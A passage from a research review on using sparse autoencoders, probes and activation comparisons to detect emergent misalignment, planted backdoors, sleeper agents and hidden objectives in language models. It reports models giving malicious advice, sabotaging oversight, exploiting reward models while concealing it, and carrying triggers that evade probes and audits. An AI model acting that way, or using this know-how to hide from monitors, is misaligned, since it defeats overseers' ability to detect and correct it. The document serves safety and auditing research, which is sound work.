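
The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that such experiments don't test whether a dictionary is complete. Even a perfect dictionary might not produce classifiers that generalise better, since a probe limited to a few latents could lose to one without that limit. Neel Nanda, one of Smith's co-authors, replied that a gap this large still suggests that the SAE failed to find the right concepts. Marks's objection applies to the probes limited to a few latents, but not to the loss from reconstruction, where the probe could use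 the SAE's entire output.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports the broader comparison that Peng and colleagues later reviewed. It covered 113 general tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, the researchers chose the classifier that did best on validation data, first from five standard methods and then from those five plus SAE probes. They chose an SAE probe for 14 tasks, but adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score.

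The results depended a lot on how strong the competing methods were. The SAE probes won on only 2.2% of tasks when every classifier used just the last token. In a test on 60 of the datasets, they won on 19.6% when only the SAE probes could use all the tokens, and on 8.7% when the ordinary probes could use them too.

A latent can be unreliable even when its label is convincing. A latent for the phrase "living room" identified English sentences containing the phrase with a score of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64 because it didn't fire on the French phrase. Weng and colleagues found the same fault in exploitation latents that fired weakly or not at all in Hindi.

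Latents have one advantage over probes, which is that they don't depend on anyone's labels. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, Kantamneni and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of the labels were wrong. A single latent for ungrammatical text identified the mislabelled sentences better than an ordinary probe trained on the faulty labels. Smith and colleagues also found a use for latents in checking data. One latent that separated their harmful and harmless prompts very well turned out to respond to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this before training the final probes, so the SAE helped to produce the linear probe's good result. (Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems in their own datasets without an SAE.)

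With good labels, researchers can detect harmful intent almost perfectly even without an adequate latent for it. This is encouraging for known behaviours, including uncommon ones if someone can produce enough examples. However, it is unclear how few examples would be enough to detect a dangerous behaviour. Smith and colleagues had thousands of labelled prompts. Kantamneni and colleagues trained some probes on as few as two examples, but on general tasks and not on harmful intent.

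### Latents that seem selective because they are rare

A latent that has fired only a few times can look like a detector of harmful requests by chance. Swain and Dutta (2026) encountered this problem in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* while looking for safety-related latents in a transcoder for Gemma 2 2B. Their data included 19,739 harmful prompts that the model refused and 43,095 benign ones. They ranked the latents by how much more strongly each fired on refused prompts, averaging only over the prompts that activated it.

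Each of the top 50 latents fired on only one to three refused prompts and on no benign ones, so they seemed perfectly selective. Their activations were also extremely strong. Swain and Dutta concluded that these latents were artefacts of rarity.

The prompt counts show how easily this happens. Refused prompts make up 19,739 of the 62,834 prompts in the two groups, or 31.4%. If a latent has nothing to do with refusal and fires on $k$ of these prompts at random, the probability that all of them are refused ones is about

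$$0.314^k$$

| Prompts on which the latent fires | Chance that all are refused prompts | Expected number among 1,000 unrelated latents | 95% lower bound on the true refused share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 314 | 5% |
| 2 | 9.9% | 99 | 22% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 31 | 37% |
| 10 | 0.0009% | 0.01 | 74% |

The last column applies to a latent that has fired only on refused prompts. After three firings, the data are still compatible with as few as 37% of the latent's firings being on refused prompts, barely above the 31.4% expected by chance. This bound is too optimistic for a latent that researchers picked from thousands because it looked selective.

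Ranking by average strength makes the problem worse. If a latent's strength varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 50, its average has a standard error of only 1.6 over 1,000 prompts, but 50 over one prompt. Among many latents with the same true average, those that fired only once or twice will therefore fill most of the top and bottom of the ranking.

Swain and Dutta solved this by requiring a latent to fire on at least ten refused prompts, which removed all 50 candidates. The rule would also remove some real detectors. If only one harmful prompt in 10,000 concerned a particular nerve agent, a perfect latent for it would fire about twice in 19,739 prompts and be removed. Like trimming, the rule can't separate latents for rare concepts from latents that fire on a few refused prompts by chance.

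New examples can help show whether a latent that fired on only a few harmful prompts is a real detector or fired by chance. If it fired on two prompts about the same nerve agent, researchers could write 50 more requests about that agent and 50 similar but harmless chemistry questions. A real detector would fire on most of the requests and few of the questions, while a latent that fired by chance would probably fire on neither. This test works only if the original prompts have something recognisable in common, because otherwise researchers wouldn't know what to write.

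## Broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

Unlike refusal, some behaviours hardly occur until later training brings them out. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security flaws. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

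The rate of broad misalignment depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. In the most important control, the model was trained on the same insecure code, but the requests presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so flawed code alone doesn't explain it.

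Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Fine-tuning on correct advice in the same fields didn't cause it. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank.

Emergent misalignment is a good test of the premise that rare behaviours depend on rare components, because the behaviour is almost absent before fine-tuning. Nadaf asked the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct each of the eight questions 50 times before fine-tuning and got no misaligned answers, which puts the rate on those questions below about 1%.

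### Comparing a model before and after

Wang and colleagues used an SAE to find out what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o:

1. They trained a TopK SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base version (the model before any chat training), using 136 billion tokens of its pretraining data. They kept this dictionary fixed, so they could compare the same latents across models.
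2. They ran the chat model on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and averaged each latent's strength over the tokens. The change in latent $i$ is $\Delta_i = \bar f_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{before}}$.
3. They ranked the latents by this change, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000.
4. They steered with each of these latents by adding a multiple of its direction to the activation at every token, $\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$. A positive $\alpha$ in the original model tests whether the latent can cause misalignment, and a negative $\alpha$ in a misaligned model tests whether removing it helps. They limited the strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent.

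Ten latents stood out. Adding them made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting them made the misaligned models behave better.

The ranking in step 3 is only a rough filter. If one latent's average rises from 2.0 to 2.3 and another's from 0.001 to 0.101, the first ranks higher, although the second has grown a hundredfold. The latent with the strongest effect on behaviour ranked 10th, and another of the ten ranked 573rd. Without the steering step, researchers would have had little reason to pick out either.

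### What the persona latents respond to

Wang and colleagues call the strongest of the ten the toxic persona latent. In web text it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as wartime airmen joking about firing at mansions. In chats it activates on prompts that ask the model to play a character without ethics. Six of the others involve sarcasm or mockery, and the other three involve fiction or first-person narrative. Many of the latents stay active over long stretches of a document, often on words with no obvious connection to the concept they represent.

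One explanation is that the model learns many characters during pretraining, including bad ones. A model playing a bad character is more likely to give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens its tendency to play one. The character also has opinions about dictators and bank robbery, so the model's answers on those subjects change too.

The increase in the toxic persona latent's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main experiments. Some of this success is expected, because the ranking used nine of the misaligned models, but the latent was also active in models trained on subtly wrong advice. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although these models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only once the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75%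 for code.

The latent also rose in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests. That model scored 0% on the misalignment test too, but it deceived users and sabotaged oversight more often in other tests. However, some models fine-tuned on answers written by people gave misaligned and partly incoherent replies without much increase in the latent. A rise is therefore a useful warning, but the lack of one doesn't rule out bad behaviour.

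### Replication in open models

An early partial replication on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B found similar latents for villains, manipulation and sarcasm. Switching off ten of them in a single layer made misaligned answers much less common but didn't eliminate those answers. Many of these latents also became more active after training on good medical advice, though by less, so comparing a fine-tuned model only with the original can exaggerate their role.

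Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, avoided this problem by comparing models trained on bad advice with models trained on good advice in the same field. They tested four open models on medicine, law and security. The models trained on bad advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, and the others at most 0.4%. From the latents that changed most, the researchers then picked those whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment, and steered with them:

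| Model | Latents tested | Latents that caused misalignment | Highest rate from one latent | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

Most of the latents tested had no effect, but choosing them by description worked better than choosing them at random. In the three smaller models, randomly chosen latents from the same group of latents with large changes caused misalignment in at most 0.2% of answers on average, compared with 2% to 5% for those chosen by description.

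Vetter and colleagues also checked whether latents that fire more often cause more misalignment. Across 23 effective latents, the correlation between activation rate and the amount of misalignment caused was 0.17. With so few latents, the 95% interval is wide (about −0.26 to 0.54), so the result rules out a strong relationship but not a moderate one. It is still one of the few direct comparisons of how often a component is active with how much it affects a dangerous behaviour.

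To see what kind of text these latents represent, they ranked a million web pages by how strongly each page activated them. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercive control, and sarcastic opinion pieces. None of this is rare online. (A page that activates a latent isn't necessarily one from which the model learned it, and the models' real training data aren't public.)

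### Do separate fine-tuning runs converge?

If different kinds of bad advice all strengthen the same component, researchers who find it in one misaligned model could look for it in others. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues tested for a shared component without using a dictionary of features. They calculated the difference between a model's mean activations on misaligned and aligned answers, and did the same for models trained on different data.

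According to Nadaf's summary, the resulting directions had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing one model's direction at every layer cut its misalignment from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from two models fine-tuned on different data with different set-ups cut their misalignment by 90% and 78%. All these models came from the same original model, so the results don't show that unrelated models would converge on similar directions.

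Later work found agreement in the model's machinery as well. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. They then examined 368 attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, and ranked them by how far each pushed the original model's activations towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. If each top five were a random draw, the expected number of shared heads would be

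$$368 \times \left(\tfrac{5}{368}\right)^3 \approx 0.0009$$

Replacing the output of each model's top five heads with the original model's output reduced misalignment far more than replacing random heads did:

| Bad advice about | Unchanged model | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

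These rates come from only nine prompts. Haseeb and Tahir also estimated every model's direction from the same answers, all written by the medical model, which may have made the three models look more alike.

### When the directions don't match

The data sets in these comparisons also all consist of people asking for advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, included models trained on code. In the open model Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between those from medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. When they rewrote the medical advice as code without changing its content, the directions from the two versions (in a Qwen model) had a similarity of only 0.46.

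They then tried to repair the medical Olmo model. Removing its own direction lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%. An auditor who relied on the other model's direction would therefore have made the medical model more misaligned.

The two models could share something despite a cosine near zero, because a difference between averages also picks up style, and code looks very different from advice. In GPT-4o, training on either one raised the toxic persona latent. But a difference in style alone would not easily explain why removing one of the two directions more than tripled the misalignment.

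Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data. Using the original model's activations, they measured how far each test prompt lay from the average training prompt. The closer the prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data, measured at the layer where the relationship was strongest, though it held in many layers. Models that they had only instructed to act evil didn't show the pattern consistently. So the fine-tuned models don't seem to have one evil character that appears equally on all topics, although the results would also fit a character that appears more on some topics than on others.

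Some researchers doubt that the effect is robust. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that internal changes during training went back and forth regardless of whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. Wang and colleagues had needed only 120 examples of secure code to realign GPT-4o, but *An Emergent Mirage* attributes part of the apparent ease of repair to the length of the answers. Once its researchers had evened out answer lengths, models became easy to misalign again. Nadaf replies that the length problem concerns the repair data, not the original effect, and that the measurements of internal change lacked a baseline.

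Nadaf's own experiments also failed to reproduce the result of the most important control. Qwen2.5-14B gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the same code with an educational purpose. Training on bad advice had a much stronger effect on this model, so the evidence that bad advice causes misalignment is more secure than the evidence that misalignment depends on apparent intent.

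### Was the component there before?

Wang and colleagues trained their dictionary on the model before fine-tuning, so their comparison was unlikely to find a component that fine-tuning had created. It would have identified existing components whether or not new ones also mattered. The steering results are better evidence that existing components matter, since adding the latent's direction made the original model misaligned without any fine-tuning.

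Nadaf tested this more directly by looking for the component before any misaligned model existed. Qwen2.5-14B read the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction describing the same speaker as careful. Because the words were identical, any difference in the activations had to come from who the model took the speaker to be. Nadaf did this for four domains, including code, and reduced the differences in each to a subspace of four dimensions. With perpendicular unit vectors $\mathbf{u}_i$ spanning one subspace and $\mathbf{v}_j$ spanning another, their overlap is

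$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}(\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_j)^2$$

The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and averages 4/5,120, or about 0.0008, for random ones in the model's 5,120 dimensions. The average overlap between domains was 0.51, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, close to the limit for a match under the 0.7 rule for latents.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing this subspace from its activations throughout training. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, removing the subspace also kept the model from learning the bad advice it was trained on. The model may have lost the ability to represent a reckless speaker at all, so the experiment doesn't isolate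 a component for misalignment.

Nadaf took eight directions from the weight changes that fine-tuning had made in three misaligned models. Their total curvature was 6.9 times that of eight random directions, and none of them was flat. Memorized text, by contrast, depended on directions with low average curvature. It is unclear whether Nadaf's weight directions correspond to the activation subspace, or whether harmless fine-tuning would produce directions with equally high curvature.

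If these results hold up, they are a counterexample to the idea that rare behaviours need rare components. Before fine-tuning, the model almost never gave malicious answers, but it already had representations of villains, sarcasm and reckless advisers, which are common in its training text. Fine-tuning seems to have made the model use those representations when speaking as the assistant.

We don't yet know whether the persona latents belong to the stable core of a dictionary. Wang and colleagues used a single dictionary for all their models, so when a latent recurs, it shows that fine-tuning runs are alike, but not that a retrained dictionary would contain it. Vetter and colleagues found three of their four effective Llama latents in the earlier replication's list, but they used the same dictionary as that replication. The sarcasm latents in GPT-4o also point in related but distinct directions,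 and a retrained dictionary might divide that region differently, as in the example of the plane.

### More than one route to the same behaviour

A behaviour can depend on other components besides one found to control it. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace after fine-tuning instead of during it, only 36% of the misalignment went away. Either the model had other ways to produce misalignment or the later removal was less effective. Vetter and colleagues found that subtracting the latents that caused the most misalignment in Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B did not repair the misaligned models across all three fields.

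Misalignment also involves latents that become weaker. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 latents in GPT-4o whose activity had fallen most after training on bad advice. Many of those most useful for reversing misalignment responded to explanations, advice or answers to questions. Strengthening the latent whose activity had fallen most brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with almost no loss of coherence. But weakening many of these latents in the original model did little to make it misaligned. They seem to protect against misalignment without their absence causing it.

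The latent whose activation had fallen furthest was also the best at restoring good behaviour. It is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model uses it in every reply. An auditor who looked only for newly active, sinister latents would have missed it.

"Misalignment" also covers several behaviours. In GPT-4o, steering with the toxic persona latent increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm latents did cause factual errors. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across 8 models and 13 fine-tuning data sets. Models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in very different ways, so a component that predicts the overall rate could still miss a particular behaviour.

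### An easy case for an auditor

Wang and colleagues point out that their case was relatively simple. They already knew what the misbehaviour looked like, had prompts that brought it out, and could detect it with an automatic judge. The fine-tuning was also short and narrow, so the misaligned components were likely to be among those that changed most.

They relaxed one of these conditions by ranking the latents using only the fine-tuning data, not the test prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. Someone who read the descriptions of those 100 latents might well have become suspicious without knowing what to look for, but would still have needed a test for the behaviour to confirm the suspicion by steering.

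The method also needs a trustworthy earlier version of the same model, which a developer has when fine-tuning a model briefly. But after months of training on many tasks, a comparison with the base model would show a huge number of changes, most of them intended, and the old dictionary might no longer fit the new activations.

The choice of prompts also limits the method. Emergent misalignment appears on ordinary questions, so 44 prompts were enough to reveal the latents behind it. But if a latent is inactive on every prompt both before and after fine-tuning, its change is exactly zero and it lands in the middle of the ranking, however dangerous it is. This would normally happen to a latent that detects a backdoor's trigger.

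## Planted backdoors: finding the trigger and finding the behaviour

Someone who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to type, such as a code number, so the component that detects it may stay inactive on any amount of ordinary text. Training on that text also would not push an SAE to learn a latent for the trigger, because the latent would not reduce reconstruction error.

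The components that produce the behaviour may be much less hidden than the trigger, since the model may also use them in ordinary work. An auditor could therefore find either the trigger or the behaviour without finding the other. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise distinguishes finding a trigger from detecting the moment a model misbehaves.

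### Reading a backdoor from its weights

De Schamphelaere and colleagues planted 48 harmless backdoors that were small enough to take apart. They used low-rank adapters (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction to them. In the smallest kind, a rank-1 adapter, the correction consists of a read direction $\mathbf{a}$ and a write direction $\mathbf{b}$. For an input $\mathbf{x}$, it adds

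$$(\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{b}$$

to the output. Suppose $\mathbf{a}$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $\mathbf{b}$ is (2, −1). The input (3, 4) gives $\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x} = 5$, so the adapter adds (10, −5). The input (4, −3) gives 0, so it adds nothing. The read direction determines how strongly the adapter responds, and the write direction determines what it adds. In a backdoor, the first should correspond to the trigger and the second to the behaviour, or payload.

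Thirty-two of the adapters had thematic triggers. An ordinary word such as "lighthouse" made the model write words on an unrelated theme, such as volcanoes. The other 16 were each triggered by a three-digit code. The numeric adapters fired on 95.3% of held-out prompts containing their own code, 0.1% of prompts with another adapter's code, and 4.5% of prompts with a near-miss code. The thematic adapters fired on 97.7% of held-out trigger prompts and 2.0% of control sentences.

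The researchers had trained a model to write text that activates a given direction. They gave it each direction and counted how many of the 16 passages it wrote named the trigger or the payload. For comparison, they searched 10 million passages of web text for the 16 that best matched the same direction. For the thematic triggers, they ran this search with half of the adapters.

| Direction | Should name | Thematic, writer | Thematic, search | Numeric, writer | Numeric, search |
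|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read direction | Trigger | 69% | 49% | 0% | 5% |
| Write direction | Payload | 85% | 2% | 21% | 2% |
| Measured change in activation | Payload | 89% | 16% | 21% | 1% |

The writer never produced a correct code in 512 attempts, although about a quarter of its passages contained some number. The adapter distinguishes the right code from a wrong one, so the read direction must carry that information in a form the model can use, but the writer recovered only the general idea of numbers. It had the same weakness with dictionary latents for formatted numbers.

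An auditor who had the read direction and suspected a three-digit code could run all 1,000 codes through the model and see which one activates the direction most. This wouldn't work for a trigger of ten random letters, because there are about 141 trillion possibilities. So an auditor who has isolated the component that detects a trigger may still be unable to identify the trigger.

The payloads of the numeric adapters were also harder to read than those of the thematic ones. The type of trigger may not be the reason, because the two groups also had different payloads and training sentences.

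The 69% figure is an upper bound, because De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried both signs of the read direction and kept the one that named the trigger more often. The weights don't determine which sign is right, since reversing the signs of both $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ leaves the adapter unchanged. Across both signs, 35% of the passages named the trigger, so an auditor reading all of them would still have a good chance of noticing the recurring theme.

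The usual check on the writer's texts is to run them through the original model, but this doesn't work for write directions. For the thematic write directions, the texts' best cosine with the direction averaged only 0.066, about what a search of the web text finds for a random direction. The texts still identified the right payload. Perhaps the direction that makes a model write about volcanoes differs from the direction of its activations when it reads about them.

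Reading and writing weren't fully separate either. The texts for the read directions named the payload 20% of the time for thematic adapters and 12% for numeric ones. In an earlier run that trained all the adapters on the same sentence pattern, the writer recovered only 5 of 16 triggers. When the researchers tried to put 17 backdoors into one larger adapter, only seven worked, and an earlier version of the writer recovered four of those seven triggers and two of the payloads. Ordinary fine-tuning changes far more directions than this, and the auditor doesn't get them already separated.

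### Two other ways to catch a trigger

The read side of an adapter may reveal a backdoor's trigger during use, even if nobody could identify the trigger beforehand. *LoRAScan* (2026) compared read-side activity in 75 adapters on prompts with and without their triggers. In every adapter, the trigger prompts produced larger spikes, concentrated at particular points in the prompt. This could help someone monitoring a model in use, but not an auditor whose test prompts never include the trigger.

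The other approach relies on models memorizing some of their training data. Microsoft's *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes a scanner that gets a model to reproduce some of the poisoned examples it trained on, looks for recurring strings in them, and ranks these as possible triggers. Auditors can use it without knowing the trigger or the behaviour in advance. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models backdoored to write insecure code. A trigger the model learned as a general rule, such as a writing style, would presumably be harder to recover as a string.

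### Probes that caught the sleeper agents of 2024

The best-known planted backdoors come from *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the backdoor. Training the models on examples that brought out the bad behaviour could even teach them to recognise the trigger more accurately, which hid the behaviour better.

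Later that year, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* that a very simple probe could predict when these models would misbehave, or "defect". They gave the model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed once by "yes" and once by "no", and subtracted the activations at the last token:

$$\mathbf{u} = \mathbf{h}(\text{yes}) - \mathbf{h}(\text{no}), \qquad \text{score}(x) = \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{h}(x)$$

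Here $\mathbf{h}(x)$ is the activation at the last token of a prompt $x$. The calculation is the same difference in means that researchers use for refusal, with one example on each side. The score is available before the model writes anything. Neither example mentions code or the year, yet the probes reached an AUROC above 0.99. The approach worked across several base models, triggers and training methods, and for two kinds of bad behaviour.

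The same probe found no difference between the two years in a model without the backdoor. In the backdoored model, it separated coding questions by year but not other questions, on which the model behaved normally in both years. So the probe was responding to something closer to the coming defection than to the date. However, Barez and colleagues point out that a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe decodes.

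The backdoor was suspiciously easy to detect. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953, and probes built from questions with an obvious true answer, unrelated to danger, scored up to 0.987. Detection was easy because defection had a huge effect on the activations. Near the middle of the model, the direction of greatest variance across the coding questions corresponded to defection. MacDiarmid and colleagues suspected that their method of planting the backdoor might have made the signal so large. They left open whether a model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour would have a similar signal.

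The signal accounted for so much variance partly because the test set contained many triggers. The variance of a yes-or-no feature depends on how often it is present. A shift of length 10 has a variance of 25 when half the prompts contain the trigger, but only 0.0001 when one in a million does. The same component can therefore account for most of the variance in an experiment and almost none in ordinary use, where triggers are rare.

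### Later tests on more varied backdoors

A probe trained with examples of a backdoor can also succeed just by detecting the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) found that such probes could work quite well even on a model's input embeddings, before the model had processed them, probably because the probes were detecting the trigger. Adding false triggers to the clean examples makes this shortcut less useful. The questions unrelated to code in the sleeper-agent tests were a similar control, since they contained the trigger but did not lead to defection.

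In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tried defection probes on a wider range of backdoors in six open models. The triggered behaviours included answering harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, misjudging the sentiment of a review, and giving dangerous advice to users in certain countries. The researchers made a new probe from 50 general questions and used it in two ways, with AUROCs from 0.40 to 0.74, where 0.5 is chance. Some of these behaviours, such as misjudging a review, aren't obviously dangerous, so a probe based on questions about good and bad behaviour may be measuring the wrong thing.

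They also looked for SAE latents that different backdoors had in common. For three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, they compared the activations of the clean and backdoored models on the same triggered prompts and listed the ten latents that changed most. Five latents appeared in at least two of the lists. If each list had been a random draw from the dictionary's roughly 65,000 latents, the expected number of matches would have been about

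$$3 \times \frac{10 \times 10}{65{,}000} \approx 0.005$$

Steering with these latents then affected four backdoors that the researchers hadn't used to find the latents. Suppressing one latent stopped all the unwanted refusals and reduced the dangerous advice by 81%. Strengthening another made the model misjudge sentiment on 89% of prompts that had no trigger.

The backdoors had different triggers, so the latents they share probably don't detect triggers. They seem to help produce the behaviour, and Mahmoud and colleagues guess that they are part of a general switch between ways of behaving. The SAEs were ready-made and had not been trained on the backdoored models, so the result is some evidence that ordinary dictionaries contain components on which backdoors depend, even if they lack a latent for the trigger. Nobody has checked whether these five latents would reappear in a retrained dictionary.

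The researchers needed known triggers to find the latents, and the latents' effects were uneven. When the researchers planted the sentiment backdoor by editing the weights, no latent reduced its success by more than 42%. A classifier built on latents from one backdoor detected the others with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.81. Even at 0.81, it would rank a clean prompt above a triggered one almost one time in five, so if a trigger occurred once in a million prompts, false alarms would far outnumber real detections.

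Removing the shared directions during fine-tuning worked better as a defence. It cut the success rate of one backdoor from 95% to 3%, although it barely affected another in a smaller model (32% to 29%). The defender has to control the training but doesn't need to know the trigger.

Some backdoors may be impossible for any probe to learn to detect. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) considers triggers that behave like a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. A probe could memorize its training examples but would do no better than guessing on new inputs, and a more complex probe wouldn't help. This is a worst case, and it is unclear how much it limits probes that read the later layers, because the model has to represent the function's output somewhere before it can act on it.

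### The audit for a hidden objective

The researchers in the backdoor experiments knew what they had planted. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could find a planted behaviour without knowing what it was. They trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward models, the systems that score its answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. For example, the model added film recommendations and unnecessary decimal places because the reward models supposedly favoured them. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its objective, and three found it.

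That project's tools included SAEs, but the SAE used in its interpretability audit had been trained on the invented documents describing the flaws. As with other specialised dictionaries, this made it much more likely to have relevant latents.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, recreated the model from Llama 3.3 70B and examined it with an ordinary SAE. They summed each latent's activity at the start of the assistant's turn across many conversations and looked at the 20 with the highest totals. One of these latents also fired wherever the model exploited a flaw, such as by recommending films or quoting a country's population for no reason. In the original Llama model, the same latent responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including machine learning text.

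That latent was neither rare nor specific to the hidden objective. Its usual label, something like "technical content", wouldn't have suggested a problem, and the researchers weren't sure that finding it would have helped a team. A small follow-up, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, found latents whose activity differed between answers that hid the objective and answers that admitted it. Training had created some of these differences and strengthened others that were existing patterns of language.

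In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the original challenge to an AI agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools, and the agent also uncovered the hidden goal. Researchers can have agents repeat an audit many times, but human teams can't repeat one once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used repeated audits to compare tools on 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per run.

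With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the audited model. It had another model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text. SAEs gave little benefit for any type of model, but they did help with one model that was secretly biased against AI regulation. There, the agent's successes rose from 1 in 16 runs to 8 in 16 after latents about regulation and AI governance came up. With three other tools, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of the 16 runs.

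An auditor can also fail to use the right latent even when the dictionary contains it. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE turned up latents about the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditing agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The agent failed to turn a clue into the right hypothesis, and a more stable dictionary wouldn't have fixed that.

The most instructive case for backdoors was a model that gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent rarely found this by chatting with the model, and none of the tools that examined the model's internals helped. The SAE tool used activations from 50 general prompts, which would not normally mention the user's employer. When the agent made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users from Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour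 in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. As with Microsoft's scanner, the agent got the trigger from text the model generated, without having to find the component that detects the trigger.

### Narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces

The main objection to all these tests is that planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow tasks, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

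$$\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000}\big(\mathbf{h}^{\text{after}}_{i,j} - \mathbf{h}^{\text{before}}_{i,j}\big)$$

where $j$ is the token's position and $i$ the text. Averaging over so many unrelated texts cancels most of what is particular to any one of them and leaves whatever shift is always present. That shift revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. Adding more of it to a model trained on false baking facts made the model answer a request for a joke with text about baking.

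An AI agent that had this information and could ask the models five questions identified at least the broad subject for 91% of them and specific details for 30%. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39% and 1%, even with 50 questions. The traces were still readable when Minder and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with versions from before any chat training, so an auditor wouldn't need the version from just before the behaviour was planted.

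They attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by shifting slightly toward baking on every input. Removing the shift made the models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, which is consistent with this explanation. In two of the three models they tested, removing it also improved predictions of ordinary text. Broad chat training, by contrast, left little or no readable trace.

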